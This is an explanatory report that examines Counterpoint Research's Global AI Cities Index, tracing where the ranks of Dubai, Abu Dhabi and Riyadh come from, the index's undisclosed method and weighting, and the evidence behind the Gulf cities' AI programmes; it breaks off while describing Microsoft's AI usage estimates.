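# Counterpoint's Global AI Cities Index and the ranking of Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Riyadh

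## What was ranked, by whom and when?

The Global AI Cities Index ranks 100 large metropolitan areas by how far each has developed and adopted artificial intelligence (AI). Counterpoint Research, a technology market research firm, compiles the index and gives each city a score out of 100. The firm published the 2025 edition in July 2025 and the 2026 edition in November 2026.

News reports in October 2026 placed Dubai fourth, Abu Dhabi eighth and Riyadh 36th in Counterpoint's Global AI Cities Index, and attributed Riyadh's lower rank to slow adoption. Dubai and Abu Dhabi are the two largest cities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Riyadh is the capital of neighbouring Saudi Arabia. Both countries have invested heavily in AI, so a gap of about thirty places seems to need explaining.

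The two Emirati rankings are genuine, but they were more than a year old by then. Counterpoint Research (2025) announced the 2025 edition on 31 July 2025, with Singapore first, followed by Seoul, Beijing, Dubai and San Francisco. Hong Kong, Tokyo and Abu Dhabi came sixth, seventh and eighth, according to Combs's *Dubai outstrips San Francisco for AI adoption and usage, report finds*, published in early August 2025 in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. The National's *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (2025), published two weeks later, also lists Abu Dhabi eighth.

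In the 2026 edition, Singapore and Seoul kept the first two places, Abu Dhabi rose to third, Dubai stayed fourth and San Francisco came fifth, according to *Абу-Даби поднялся на третье место в рейтинге городов мира по развитию ИИ* (2026), a summary of Counterpoint's announcement published by the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ on 24 November 2026. Technical Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi ranks third in AI Cities Index*, published the next day, reports that Abu Dhabi was eighth in 2025. *أبوظبي الثالثة عالمياً في مؤشر المدن الأكثر تقدماً بالذكاء الاصطناعي.. ودبي الرابعة* (راغب, 2026), on CNN's Arabic business site, also puts Abu Dhabi eighth in the previous year's ranking.

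Abu Dhabi's rank shows that the October 2026 reports used the 2025 edition, because the city was eighth only in that edition. Dubai was fourth in both editions, so its rank doesn't show which one they used. Counterpoint had published nothing newer at the time, and others had also kept using the 2025 edition. The National (2026) was still citing it in February 2026. But readers who saw the figures in October would naturally have taken them for 2026 results, and by the end of November Abu Dhabi's was wrong.

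Kanchwala (2026), in *AI Cities Index 2026*, reports that Counterpoint compared Singapore's latest results with those of a "2024 study". This could be a round of the index before the 2025 edition, or the 2025 edition itself, labelled with the year in which much of the counted activity took place. The second reading seems a little more likely, since the coverage of the 2026 edition otherwise measures every rise and fall against 2025.

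### The origin of Riyadh's 36th place

Riyadh's number is harder to trace, because it does not appear on any public Counterpoint page. The firm's 2025 release ranks only the top 15 cities, in a chart, and mentions Riyadh in the text without giving it a rank. Counterpoint lists Riyadh among the fastest-growing AI cities, along with Bengaluru, Hangzhou and São Paulo. It also describes Riyadh as a city to watch and the seat of a $100-billion Saudi AI investment initiative, and it mentions that the telecoms operator STC used AI to manage 5G traffic there during a festival.

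Some ranks below 15th, where the public chart ends, were still reported. One appears in Lokmat Times' *Bengaluru ranks 26th in global AI City Index, Singapore secures top spot* (2025), an Indian agency story of 4 August. The release is a summary of a longer report, which Counterpoint Research's *Global AI Cities Index, 2025* (2025) lists under a service named AI 360. A journalist with the full table or a contact at the firm could have learned Riyadh's rank in the same way. The other two ranks in the October reports belong to the 2025 edition, so Riyadh's probably does too, though only the full table could confirm this.

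The number could have come from another index, and two with similar names were in the news that autumn. One is the Intelligent Cities Index, which covers 61 cities and is produced by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. Counting down the list in BCG (2026) puts Dubai second, Abu Dhabi 20th and Riyadh 33rd. *Hong Kong Trails Singapore in New Global AI Cities Ranking*, published by finews.asia, confirms that BCG's 36th city is Hong Kong. None of the three October figures fits.

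The other is The Observer's AI Cities Index 2026, whose name differs from Counterpoint's by one word. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (البيان) covered it on 24 September in *أبوظبي ودبي بين أفضل 15 مدينة عالمياً في تبني الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), a headline that puts Abu Dhabi and Dubai among the world's top 15 cities for AI adoption. If they had placed fourth and eighth, the editor would surely have written "top ten", so this index looks like a poor match too.

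Counterpoint's 2025 release does not attribute Riyadh's rank to slow adoption. The only region the firm criticises in it is Europe. Marc Einstein, the research director who speaks for the index, found about half as much activity there as in North America and blamed a more difficult regulatory environment. He said only that the Middle East was the region to watch. The remark about slow adoption therefore probably came from the reporter or someone the reporter spoke to. Counterpoint may have written something similar in the full report, but that would be hard to square with its summary, which names Riyadh among the fastest growers. Riyadh's rank is easier to explain, since a city can grow quickly from a low base and still be 36th.

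The October reports about African cities also come from BCG's index. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), a story by Emma Okonji that first ran in the Lagos newspaper This Day on 15 October, describes Lagos, Johannesburg, Casablanca and Cairo as high adopters of AI by world standards. Counterpoint had no part in that finding, and BCG looked at different cities and asked different questions. BCG put all four cities in its lowest maturity tier, though it rated their residents among the keenest users. That month's news did not draw on a single table that ranked Casablanca above Riyadh, though a reader could easily have thought it did.

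| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 31 July 2025 | Counterpoint publishes the 2025 edition: Dubai fourth, Abu Dhabi eighth |
| 4 August 2025 | Indian press reports Bengaluru's 26th place, from below the public top 15 |
| July 2026 | BCG publishes its first Intelligent Cities Index |
| 24 September 2026 | Al Bayan covers The Observer's AI Cities Index |
| October 2026 | Reports give Dubai fourth, Abu Dhabi eighth and Riyadh 36th |
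| 15 October 2026 | This Day reports BCG's findings on four African cities |
| 24 November 2026 | First reports of Counterpoint's 2026 edition: Abu Dhabi third, Dubai fourth |

### Counterpoint and its clients

Counterpoint became known for its research on hardware. It describes itself as a global market research firm specialising in products across the technology industry, and it covers areas including smartphones, displays, semiconductors, cars and, more recently, AI. It sells market data, analysis and consulting. The clients it lists include smartphone manufacturers, chipmakers, "channel players" (distributors and retailers) and Big Tech, but not city governments.

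The client list helps explain the index's purpose. Much of the 2025 release covers suppliers, with little on city policy. Counterpoint counted "AI City-influencing events" for each large technology company and found Microsoft the most active, followed closely by Google and Amazon. It also covered telecoms operators city by city, including fibre in Beijing, data centres in Osaka and AI chip rental in Singapore. This information shows companies that sell chips or cloud computing where their customers are. A mayor might also find it useful, but is a less obvious buyer.

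It also means that the firm earns its money from the kind of company whose activity it counts. Counterpoint names no clients in the release, so an outsider cannot check whether Microsoft, for example, is one of them. This arrangement is normal in market research and is not evidence that anyone bought a place in the ranking. More likely, analysts who follow technology vendors will hear quickly about a vendor's new data centre or training scheme, but may never hear that a hospital's staff have started using a chatbot.

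### What a composite index is

Counterpoint's table is a composite index, meaning that each city's score is a weighted sum of several scaled measures. The meaning of a city's rank depends on how that score is calculated.

Scaling comes first, because the raw measures are in different units. Nobody can add a number of projects to a broadband speed. A common method gives the lowest city 0 and the highest 100 and spreads the rest between them. If the lowest city has 10 AI projects and the highest has 210, a city with 110 gets 100 × (110 − 10) / (210 − 10) = 50. The compiler then gives each measure a weight, which is its share of the total score, and adds up:

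score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a city's scaled result on one measure, each w is that measure's weight, and the weights sum to 1.

The choice of weights can decide which city ranks first. In an invented example, City A scores 80 for announced projects and 30 for residents' use of AI, while City B scores 50 and 70. If projects carry 70% of the weight, A leads by 65 points to 56. With equal weights, B leads by 60 to 55. A ranks first only when projects carry more than about 57% of the weight. No fact makes one set of weights correct, so the compiler has to judge which measures matter more.

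The ranks don't show how far apart the scores are. In the 2026 edition, 1.4 points separate first place from third.

### Three ways to measure adoption

The word "adoption" causes most of the confusion here. Counterpoint describes its index as a study of AI adoption, but says in a note under its 2025 chart that the scoring measures "the development of AI in each city". Combs describes it as a test of affinity and readiness. These are different things. In the narrower sense, AI adoption is the actual use of AI by residents, firms or public bodies, as distinct from plans, spending or capacity. Researchers measure it in roughly three ways.

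Counterpoint's method is mainly to count projects. For the 2025 edition, its analysts reviewed more than 5,000 initiatives, meaning AI projects or programmes by a government, company or university in a city, or about 50 per city on average. ICTbusiness' *Top AI Cities Focus on Healthcare, Education, and City Management* reports that 290 of the initiatives were in education, and that the most common kind, at 29%, was bringing AI into the school curriculum. Projects are public and fairly easy to find, and the same search works for governments and companies. But Counterpoint counts a project once someone announces it, whether or not anyone uses the result, which presumably favours cities that publicise their projects heavily. Initiatives also differ in scale, from a new curriculum for every school in a city to a tutoring chatbot on trial at one college.

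Counterpoint also considers communications infrastructure, data centres and supercomputers, university output and the strength of the start-up scene. All of these make AI easier to adopt, but a city can have plenty of each and still have few residents who use AI in a typical week.

Surveys come closer to measuring use because they ask people about it directly. BCG, for example, found that the residents who use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code on request) most often are also the most optimistic about it, which a list of projects could not show. But people misremember how often they do things, and online panels tend to miss people who are rarely online, who are also the least likely to use AI. Small samples are another problem when comparing cities. With 400 respondents drawn at random, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so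 a survey of that size could not reliably tell a city at 60% from one at 64%, though a ranking would still put one above the other.

Usage logs record behaviour directly, so they don't rely on people's memories. A company that runs a chatbot knows how many accounts are active and how many requests they send, and it can estimate their locations from network addresses. But each company sees only its own customers, so its logs understate AI use in a city that prefers a rival's product. Network addresses also identify countries much more reliably than cities, and people who route their traffic through a server abroad appear in the wrong place. Counterpoint mentions neither surveys nor logs among the inputs it names for 2025, though its list ends with "among other factors".

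The October reports attributed Riyadh's rank to slow adoption. How much people use AI can be tested with surveys and usage logs, but mostly not with a count of initiatives. Riyadh might have come 36th because it had fewer announced projects than Dubai, weaker university output or fewer start-ups, regardless of how much its residents used AI.

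## How does Counterpoint score a city, and can its ranks be compared across years?

Counterpoint's analysts start with a list of AI projects and use it to give each city a score out of 100. Outsiders can see how many projects are on the list and which cities score highest, but very little of how the projects are converted into scores. The firm also changed its categories between the 2025 and 2026 editions, so it is hard to tell how much of a move such as Abu Dhabi's rise from eighth to third reflects change in the city and how much reflects change in the scoring.

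### From a list of projects to a score

Counterpoint's analysts start with what they call the 100 largest metropolitan areas, but they don't say what "largest" means. Population alone would probably leave out Abu Dhabi, which is smaller than many Chinese and Indian cities, so they seem to have used some other criterion as well. The choice of cities matters most to a city in the middle of the table, because each stronger city the analysts add pushes it down a place.

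Counterpoint next collects initiatives. The 2025 edition drew on more than 5,000 and, according to ICTbusiness, covered 20 industries. For 2026, *서울, 美·中 제치고 ‘글로벌 AI 도시’ 2년 연속 2위…부산도 26계단 껑충* (차, 2026), in the South Korean newspaper Herald Business, reports about 6,000, or 60 per city. *Asia domina el desarrollo de la IA* (2026), from the Chilean broadcaster 24 Horas, reports "more than 6,000".

One source compares the 6,000 with about 4,800 a year earlier, but Counterpoint's own 2025 release claimed over 5,000. The firm may since have removed duplicates or dropped projects that no longer met its definition. The list grew by about 25% if the earlier total was 4,800, and by at most 20% if it was over 5,000.

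It is also unclear how long a project stays on the list. If Counterpoint keeps counting a project that began in 2024, the list measures what a city has built over time. If it counts only the past year's news, a city that finished putting AI into all its clinics in 2025 could fall in the 2026 ranking even though every clinic still uses it.

The analysts then score each city in a set of categories. The 2026 edition has ten, and Technical Review Middle East names five: public-sector initiatives, private-sector initiatives, AI governance (the rules and oversight that apply to AI), mobile broadband, and a new one called AI City App. Counterpoint also reportedly began to score physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots, vehicles and other machines. The remaining categories presumably cover the data centres, universities and start-ups that already counted in 2025. Kanchwala groups the categories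 under three headings: government and city initiatives, business and investment, and infrastructure and research.

Abu Dhabi's city app received 5.00, the highest possible mark, so Counterpoint seems to mark at least that category out of five, to two decimal places. It is unclear how it turns 60 projects, a set of broadband speeds and a university's output into such marks. It could count projects, which would favour Tokyo, count them per resident, which would favour Abu Dhabi, or have an analyst judge how important each one is.

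### What Counterpoint has not published

The public material does not include the weights, the scoring rules or the full table of 100 cities. The Counterpoint Research page for the 2025 report lists only the inputs. Press accounts of the 2026 edition add category names, a few scores and the top 15. Counterpoint sells the full report, so it has a commercial reason to withhold the table. That reason applies less to the weights, which could be stated briefly.

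BCG discloses more about its scoring in the Intelligent Cities Index than Counterpoint does. A table lists each city's total alongside separate results for outcomes, strategy, adoption, ways of working and enablers, so readers can at least see which categories raised the total.

The standard guide to these choices is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It treats all weights as value judgements, including equal weights and those produced by statistical methods. Equal weighting can also count the same thing twice when two measures overlap. Counterpoint's categories seem open to this problem. A technology company that builds a data centre in a city has both launched a private-sector initiative and added to the city's infrastructure, so one building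 could raise the city's score in two categories.

The handbook also warns that when scores are added up, high ones can offset low ones. In its example, one country has values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four measures, and another has 6, 6, 6 and 6. Both average 6, but multiplying the values and taking the fourth root (the geometric mean) gives about 2.1 for the uneven country and 6 for the even one. Counterpoint's Marc Einstein said of the 2026 results that the cities moving ahead were those where government, industry and infrastructure developed together. If Counterpoint simply adds up its categories, as most compilers do, a city gets no extra points for developing them together, and a city with two excellent categories and one poor one can tie with a city that is fairly good at all three.

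The handbook recommends repeating the calculation with other reasonable weights and methods, then publishing how far each rank moves. Counterpoint's public material does not include such results.

There is also no agreed standard for judging Counterpoint's index. Oxford Insights' *Cities Integrating AI Into Public Services With No Common Framework* (2026) reported in October that cities had no shared way of assessing their readiness for AI. Oxford Insights, which compiles an index of national governments' readiness for AI, proposed a city version based on a study of Abu Dhabi. That would fill the gap, but an index modelled on one city may favour that city. Counterpoint's app category raises the same problem.

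### The 2026 scores and the distances between them

Kanchwala gives the scores of the top ten cities in 2026, and 24 Horas lists the next five places. The 2025 ranks of the top eight cities come from Combs (2025). Bengaluru's 2025 rank comes from an August 2025 agency story in the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, and Busan's comes from 차.

| City | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | 2026 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
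| Singapore | 1 | 1 | 65.9 |
| Seoul | 2 | 2 | 64.9 |
| Abu Dhabi | 8 | 3 | 64.5 |
| Dubai | 4 | 4 | 62.4 |
| San Francisco | 5 | 5 | 57 |
| London | below 8 | 6 | 52.6 |
| Beijing | 3 | 7 | 51.4 |
| Shanghai | below 8 | 8 | 46.6 |
| Shenzhen | below 8 | 9 | 46.5 |
| Hong Kong | 6 | 10 | 43.1 |
| Tokyo | 7 | 11 | – |
| Bengaluru | 26 | 15 | – |
| Busan | 63 | 37 | – |

Boston, New York and Washington took places 12 to 14. Riyadh is not in the top 15.

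The gaps between cities' scores are very uneven. The top four cities are within 3.5 points of each other, while San Francisco, in fifth, is 5.4 points behind fourth place. Shanghai scored only 0.1 points higher than Shenzhen. I would trust a statement like "Dubai is one of four cities well ahead of the rest" much more than "Dubai is fourth".

Scores below the top ten must be close together. Seoul scored about 2.5 times the average of all 100 cities, according to 차, which puts that average near 26 and the total near 2,600. The top ten account for 555 of those points, so the other 90 cities average about 23. Because those 90 scores all fall between zero and Hong Kong's 43.1, the average gap between consecutive places is less than half a point, compared with about 2.5 points within the top ten.

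Riyadh's 36th place is probably from 2025, while the scores are from 2026. If the 2025 scores had a similar spread, 36th and 30th place could be two or three points apart, and a change of weights might easily reverse their order. But in 2026 every city below tenth place was at least 19 points behind Dubai, which is too large a gap for a small adjustment to close. Riyadh's exact rank is therefore not very informative, but the finding that it is far below Dubai on Counterpoint's measures is probably reliable.

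Busan's 26-place rise may also partly reflect a change in what Counterpoint scores. 차 credits the city's work on port logistics, manufacturing and self-driving transport. That work could plausibly have raised Busan's score, but it is also close to physical AI, which Counterpoint had just begun to score.

### Why Singapore lost 18 points and stayed first

*Singapore Named World's Best AI City 2025* (Ridwan, 2025) reports that Singapore scored 84 out of 100 in 2025. In 2026 it scored 65.9 and still came first. The scale must have changed, because nothing in the coverage suggests that AI in Singapore shrank by a fifth. Kanchwala describes growth, with private projects overtaking public ones and foreign firms opening AI centres and research laboratories there.

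The new categories alone don't seem to explain Singapore's lower score, although a city that did well on the old categories may do badly on the new ones. Suppose that the 2026 edition has ten equally weighted categories, that the app and physical AI are the two new ones, and that the other eight made up the whole 2025 index. If Singapore had kept its 84% average on those eight and scored zero on the new two, its total would have been 0.8 × 84 = 67.2, which is higher than its actual score. If it scored a more plausible four out of five on both new categories, its average on the other eight would have to be about 62%.

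If Counterpoint kept the same weights and replaced no more than two categories, it must also have marked the old categories more harshly. Changing the weights or replacing more categories would make the years at least as hard to compare.

A city's score can also fall with no change in the rules if the analysts score each city against the leader. For example, a city with 120 projects would get five out of five in a year when no other city had more. If another city reached 180 the next year, the first city would get 3.3 even if it still had 120. Counterpoint hasn't said whether it scores cities this way or against a fixed standard.

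Ranks avoid part of this problem. If every city's score fell by a fifth, the order would stay the same, which is why the press compares ranks and not scores. But new categories and weights do not affect all cities equally. Beijing fell from third to seventh, and Hong Kong and Tokyo also fell four places each. The published figures don't show whether Beijing slowed down, Abu Dhabi and London sped up, or Beijing kept pace but lost places because of the new method, for example because its city app is mediocre.

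Counterpoint could show whether its ranks are comparable across years by scoring the 2025 data again under the 2026 rules and publishing both sets of ranks. It does not appear to have published such a rescoring. The 2026 coverage repeats the previous year's ranks as Counterpoint announced them in July 2025, such as Abu Dhabi's eighth place and Beijing's third.

Singapore, Seoul, Dubai and San Francisco ranked first, second, fourth and fifth in both editions, although the two editions used different sets of categories. Their ranks evidently don't depend on the details of either set, which makes them somewhat more convincing. However, the change in method makes a rise or fall in rank harder to interpret.

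### How much one category can do

Counterpoint does not disclose its weights, so outsiders can only assume some and work out the resulting scores. The simplest assumption is that all ten categories count equally and that Counterpoint marks each out of five. The maximum would then be 50 marks, doubled to give a score out of 100, so each mark would be worth two points of the total.

Abu Dhabi received five for its app, in the first year that Counterpoint scored this category. A mark of three would have reduced its total to 64.5 − 4 = 60.5 and put it in fourth place, behind Dubai, which scored 62.4. Any mark below 3.95 would have put it behind Dubai, so the order of the two cities depends on about one mark in this category.

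Technical Review Middle East reports that Counterpoint used TAMM, Abu Dhabi's app for government services, as the benchmark for the category's highest tier. TAMM's score of 5.00, the only one among the 100 cities, therefore largely follows from how the firm defined the top mark.

Using TAMM to set the top mark is defensible, since scoring against the best example in a sample is common practice. Counterpoint also had criteria that don't mention any one city. It gave the highest marks to apps that personalise their services, act before the user asks and complete a transaction from start to finish, and it ignored how many apps a city publishes. An analyst applying those criteria to 100 cities' apps might well have found TAMM the best. Even so, the choice makes one government's design the standard for everyone. A city that offers the same services through a website, or through separate apps for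 transport, health and tax, may lose marks even though its residents can get just as much done.

Under the same assumptions, the app category could explain at most two of the five places Abu Dhabi gained in rising from eighth to third. Without that category, Abu Dhabi has 27.25 marks from the other nine. London has only 26.3 from all ten, so it would stay behind even if its app had scored zero. San Francisco would overtake Abu Dhabi only if its own app had scored below 1.25. Dubai would do so with an app mark below 3.95, which is quite possible. Abu Dhabi would therefore have come third, fourth or, at worst, fifth. This conclusion would be weaker if the app carried 20% of the weight instead of 10%, because London could also pass Abu Dhabi if its own app had scored about two or less.

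Abu Dhabi received the maximum mark for AI governance and mobile broadband as well as for its app. If all ten categories have equal weight, those three supply 30 of the city's 64.5 points. The other seven supply 34.5 out of a possible 70, an average of just under 2.5 marks out of five. A geometric mean, which lowers the score of a city with uneven marks, would give Abu Dhabi at most 60.9, while Dubai would keep its 62.4 if its marks were all equal. Dubai's category marks are not public, so nobody outside Counterpoint can say which city would rank higher.

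These three marks are public because they make Abu Dhabi look good. The article that reports them gives none of the city's lower marks, and it quotes the chairman of the government department that built TAMM. None of the three measures how many people use AI or how often.

### What a city gains by counting projects

Counting initiatives is a reasonable method because projects are publicly documented almost everywhere, while few cities publish comparable figures on how many firms or residents use AI. A survey large enough to compare 100 cities would be expensive. With an average of 60 initiatives per city, a few mistakes shouldn't matter much.

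Announcements also come before surveys can detect use. A hospital group that signs a contract for an AI system this year may start using it next year, and only then would a survey begin to pick it up. Chipmakers and cloud companies, the sort of clients Counterpoint has, want to know where demand will be, so a list of plans may be more useful to them than a measure of present use.

The list is only part of the index, so the index is more than a tally of press releases. If public-sector and private-sector initiatives are two of ten equally weighted categories, they make up 20% of the score. The share based on project counts could be larger, because those counts may also feed categories such as physical AI.

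Besides favouring cities that publicise their projects, the method should favour large cities, which have more agencies, universities and companies to announce things, unless Counterpoint adjusts for size. Analysts will also find more of the projects that are reported in languages they read. A government that announces five small schemes may score higher than one that runs a single large scheme.

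The clearest example is in Counterpoint Research's 2025 release, which ranks Dallas first for supercomputing, ahead of Beijing, because of a supercomputer plant belonging to the chip designer Nvidia. Most of the supercomputers made there will run elsewhere. Nvidia announced the plant in April 2025, three months before the ranking came out, and expected volume production to take at least a year. The ranking makes sense as a guide to where the industry is investing, but it doesn't measure the computing power available in Dallas or how much of it is used.

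A similar doubt applies to data centres. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, had signed 89 data-centre projects by the middle of 2026, according to *全球大模型都出自哪些城市？京杭占三成* (吴, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. 方煜 (Fang Yu), a researcher at the China Academy of Urban Planning and Design, told Yicai that in such places he would next track who uses the computing power, whether they place long-term orders, and whether local firms build services around those orders. He considers these better indicators of lasting local income than the number of signed projects. He was talking about the benefit to the local economy, but a count of initiatives also doesn't show who uses the computing power.

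Dividing the initiatives into public and private also favours cities whose governments are active in AI. ПРАЙМ quotes Counterpoint's explanation that US cities trail mainly because their local authorities do relatively little to develop AI. This lowers San Francisco's score, even though OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. In Seoul, by contrast, the public sector accounts for 51.2% of the AI activity that Counterpoint recorded. It is reasonable for an index of cities to score their governments, but San Francisco's fifth place does not mean that AI is less advanced there than in Dubai.

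Ranking cities by the notable AI models they produce gives a very different order. The academy's researchers took 169 such models, recorded by the research group Epoch AI between January 2025 and September 2026, and assigned them to cities. Only 11 cities or urban areas had produced any. The San Francisco Bay Area had 74, Hangzhou 27 and Beijing 24. Hangzhou is not in Counterpoint's top 15. Organisations with parent companies in the United States, China and South Korea made 98.2% of the models, leaving three for the rest of the world. Singapore, Abu Dhabi, Dubai and London therefore had no more than three between them, though all four are in Counterpoint's top six.

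Counterpoint's order could still be right, because building a famous model isn't adoption either, and a city can make good use of models from elsewhere. The academy's report places Singapore, Abu Dhabi and Dubai among its strongest cities for networks and data centres, which is closer to Counterpoint's ranking. The two lists differ most where the academy's report counts finished models and Counterpoint counts projects, policies and networks.

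Cities also know they are being ranked. *関連情報調査 報告書*, a study that consultants prepared for Tokyo's metropolitan government, advises it on which digital rankings to concentrate on. The consultants looked for rankings that would raise Tokyo's profile abroad and in which it could expect to rise, and they narrowed the list partly by how well the steps available to the city were likely to work. This isn't improper, and some of what lifts a city in a ranking also helps its residents. But projects are among the easiest things for a government to add. It can launch another pilot scheme within weeks, or present one programme as four, whereas a faster mobile network takes years and a lot of money. There is no sign that any city has padded its list of projects for Counterpoint, but the firm's public material doesn't explain how its analysts would notice if one did.

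## Why do Dubai and Abu Dhabi rank so high?

Counterpoint attributes the two cities' high ranks mainly to government programmes. These programmes exist, but some had hardly started in July 2025, and Counterpoint's Marc Einstein overstated at least two of the three he named for Dubai. Separate figures from Microsoft suggest that the UAE has the highest share of people using generative AI of any country it measures. Dubai and Abu Dhabi therefore seem to be leaders in AI adoption, but probably not because of the programmes Einstein named.

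### Dubai's strategists, teachers and prompters

Counterpoint Research quotes Einstein explaining why Dubai outscored San Francisco in the 2025 edition. He said that the city had an AI strategist in every government department, that all teachers were getting AI training, and that a programme called "One Prompter" would train a million AI engineers. He also mentioned heavy government investment in AI, in industries from energy to media production. According to Combs, Counterpoint said that partnerships between Nvidia and du, a Dubai telecoms operator, had also raised the city's rank.

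The claim about strategists is the most accurate. Dubai's AI plan of April 2024 called for a chief AI officer in every government body, and the government appointed 22 of them that June. The Dubai Protocol Department's published list includes the department itself, the police, customs, the health authority, the public prosecution, and the electricity and water authority. These bodies run many of the services residents deal with, although 22 appointments don't prove that every department has an officer. The group was still active in November 2025, when the crown prince met its members at a government conference, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed meets with Chief AI Officers of government entities* (2025). It is much harder to check from outside how much these officers have changed their departments' daily work.

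Einstein's claim about teachers seems to have been premature. Three months after he made it, The National's *UAE teachers to be trained in use of AI to prepare pupils* (2025) reported that the UAE had just set out plans for a "Teachers Track", run by the national AI office with Microsoft. Large-scale training followed in 2026, when Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company Alef Education put about 25,000 educators at 710 schools through an AI literacy programme between 11 May and 30 June, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE trains 25,000 teachers in AI in seven weeks*. That is about 35 per school, which could be most of the staff in a small school. But the programme covered the whole country, so only some of the 25,000 work in Dubai.

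Also in May 2026, the UAE Ministry of Education's *Ministry of Education and Hamdan Bin Mohammed Smart University launch the National* (2026) announced a further programme, open to every teacher the ministry employs. Most pupils in Dubai go to private schools, whose teachers the ministry does not employ. For those schools, the port operator DP World is backing a programme that should reach about 80,500 students through some 3,600 teachers, according to the Dubai Media Office. A few schools will help design it first, followed by classroom pilots and teacher training, then a wider rollout. Dubai's private schools had roughly 387,000 pupils in the 2024–25 school year, so the full programme would reach only about a fifth of them.

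Some independent evidence suggests that teachers needed the training. *The Impact of AI-Literacy Training on High School Teachers*, a British University in Dubai study of 13 UAE schools, describes the use of AI in high schools as still insufficient because teachers lack the skills. This is the study's premise, not a measurement of all schools, but it fits poorly with the idea that training was already universal in 2025.

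The third programme is actually called One Million Prompters. According to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches the ‘One Million Prompters’ initiative*, the crown prince launched it in May 2024 to teach a million people prompt engineering, or how to write effective instructions for an AI system, within three years. The programme's own page, *One Million Prompters*, describes an introductory course on what AI is, how to write prompts and how to use AI tools at work and for creative projects. The course doesn't train AI engineers, who build such tools and need years of study to do so.

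Registration for the course opened in January 2025, according to the Dubai Media Office, about six months before Counterpoint published its ranking. There seems to be no public count of people who have finished it. The organisers call it a global initiative, so graduates may live outside Dubai. A million graduates living in Dubai would be about a quarter of the city's population.

The UAE has a second programme with a target of one million. The Dubai Protocol Department describes "1 Million Talents in AI in the UAE" as part of a partnership with Microsoft, and the Teachers Track is part of a drive to train a million people by 2027. An analyst counting initiatives could easily record the Microsoft partnership, the million-talent target and the teacher training as three separate projects, although they overlap, and One Million Prompters as a fourth.

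When the 2025 edition appeared, Dubai had its chief AI officers in place and its prompting course open, but most of the teacher training had not yet happened. Its fourth place was therefore based partly on plans. The government carried out a good part of the training within a year, which supports the argument that announcements can be an early sign of adoption.

### Abu Dhabi's AI-native government

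Abu Dhabi wants to become the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027, meaning one with AI built into its public services and internal procedures from the start. The emirate's Department of Government Enablement set out the plan in January 2025, with a budget of 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion, or roughly $860 per resident) for 2025 to 2027. The government aims to automate all its processes, introduce more than 200 AI tools and move its computing to a sovereign cloud, meaning data centres under the emirate's own legal control. The budget also covers cloud computing and ordinary digital systems, so spending on AI itself must be less than the total.

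Residents see the plan mostly through TAMM, the government app that helped Abu Dhabi to third place in Counterpoint's 2026 edition. Technical Review Middle East reports that the department built the app with more than 45 other public bodies and that it offers over 1,200 public and private services. AutoGov, a feature added in October 2025, can detect when a user's driving licence is about to expire and renew it for them. It also settles payments and books healthcare appointments.

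This could save people a lot of time, but not all of it requires AI. Banks have paid regular bills automatically for decades, and a system needs only a date and a stored payment card to renew a licence on time. AI is more useful when a person describes a problem in their own words and the app has to work out which of 1,200 services fits. The difficult part of AutoGov may be getting dozens of agencies to share records and accept each other's approvals.

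TAMM reportedly serves 4.9 million users. Abu Dhabi emirate had only about 4.1 million residents in 2024, including children, so the total probably includes visitors, people who have moved away or duplicate accounts. It is better read as the number of accounts than the number of residents who use the app in a typical month.

Reported customer satisfaction was 94.5%, up from 78% in 2022, before the department added AI to the app. If both figures are right, the share of users who were not satisfied fell by three quarters. These are the government's own figures, and a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of AI. The department could also have added services, redesigned screens and fixed faults in those years, any of which might have raised satisfaction. The people answering may also have changed as the app grew. A better test would be to add AI to some services a few months before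 others and compare satisfaction with the two sets of services over the same period.

### G42, the university and the 5-gigawatt campus

The 2026 edition also credits Abu Dhabi with activity in education, finance, healthcare, software and data centres. The organisations it names include G42, Presight, Microsoft and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI).

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group founded in 2018. Its businesses run data centres, supply cloud computing to the government and develop AI models, and they include Presight, a data-analysis company. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Counterpoint separates public from private activity, but G42's ties to the state mean that an analyst could reasonably put its projects in either category.

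The UAE announced MBZUAI in 2019, two years after appointing its first minister for AI. The university trains researchers and publishes research, so it can contribute to Counterpoint's measure of university output every year, even without new government announcements. Abu Dhabi was therefore already interested in AI before the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The largest project is a data centre campus that the UAE is developing with the United States. The two governments announced it in May 2025 with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, slightly less than the capacity of the UAE's Barakah nuclear power station. G42 is building the first large section, Stargate UAE, which has a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt and which OpenAI and the software company Oracle are to operate. Its backers expected the first 200 megawatts, or 4% of the campus's planned capacity, to start running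 in 2026. In February 2026, Combs's *Singapore, Chile and UAE lead in AI adoption, study finds* still described the 5 gigawatts in the future tense.

The announcement came about ten weeks before Counterpoint published the 2025 edition. If the campus added to Abu Dhabi's score that year, Counterpoint was counting a planned facility. Even when the campus is running, much of its computing power may serve customers abroad.

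### Do people in the UAE use AI?

Microsoft publishes the most detailed international estimates of AI use. It measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. The latest edition covers April to June 2026. Microsoft released it on 21 September with figures for 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

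Microsoft cannot observe everyone, so it must estimate. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains that the company starts with anonymous telemetry, the usage data its own products send back, and then adjusts for the market shares of different devices and operating systems, the number of people online, and population.

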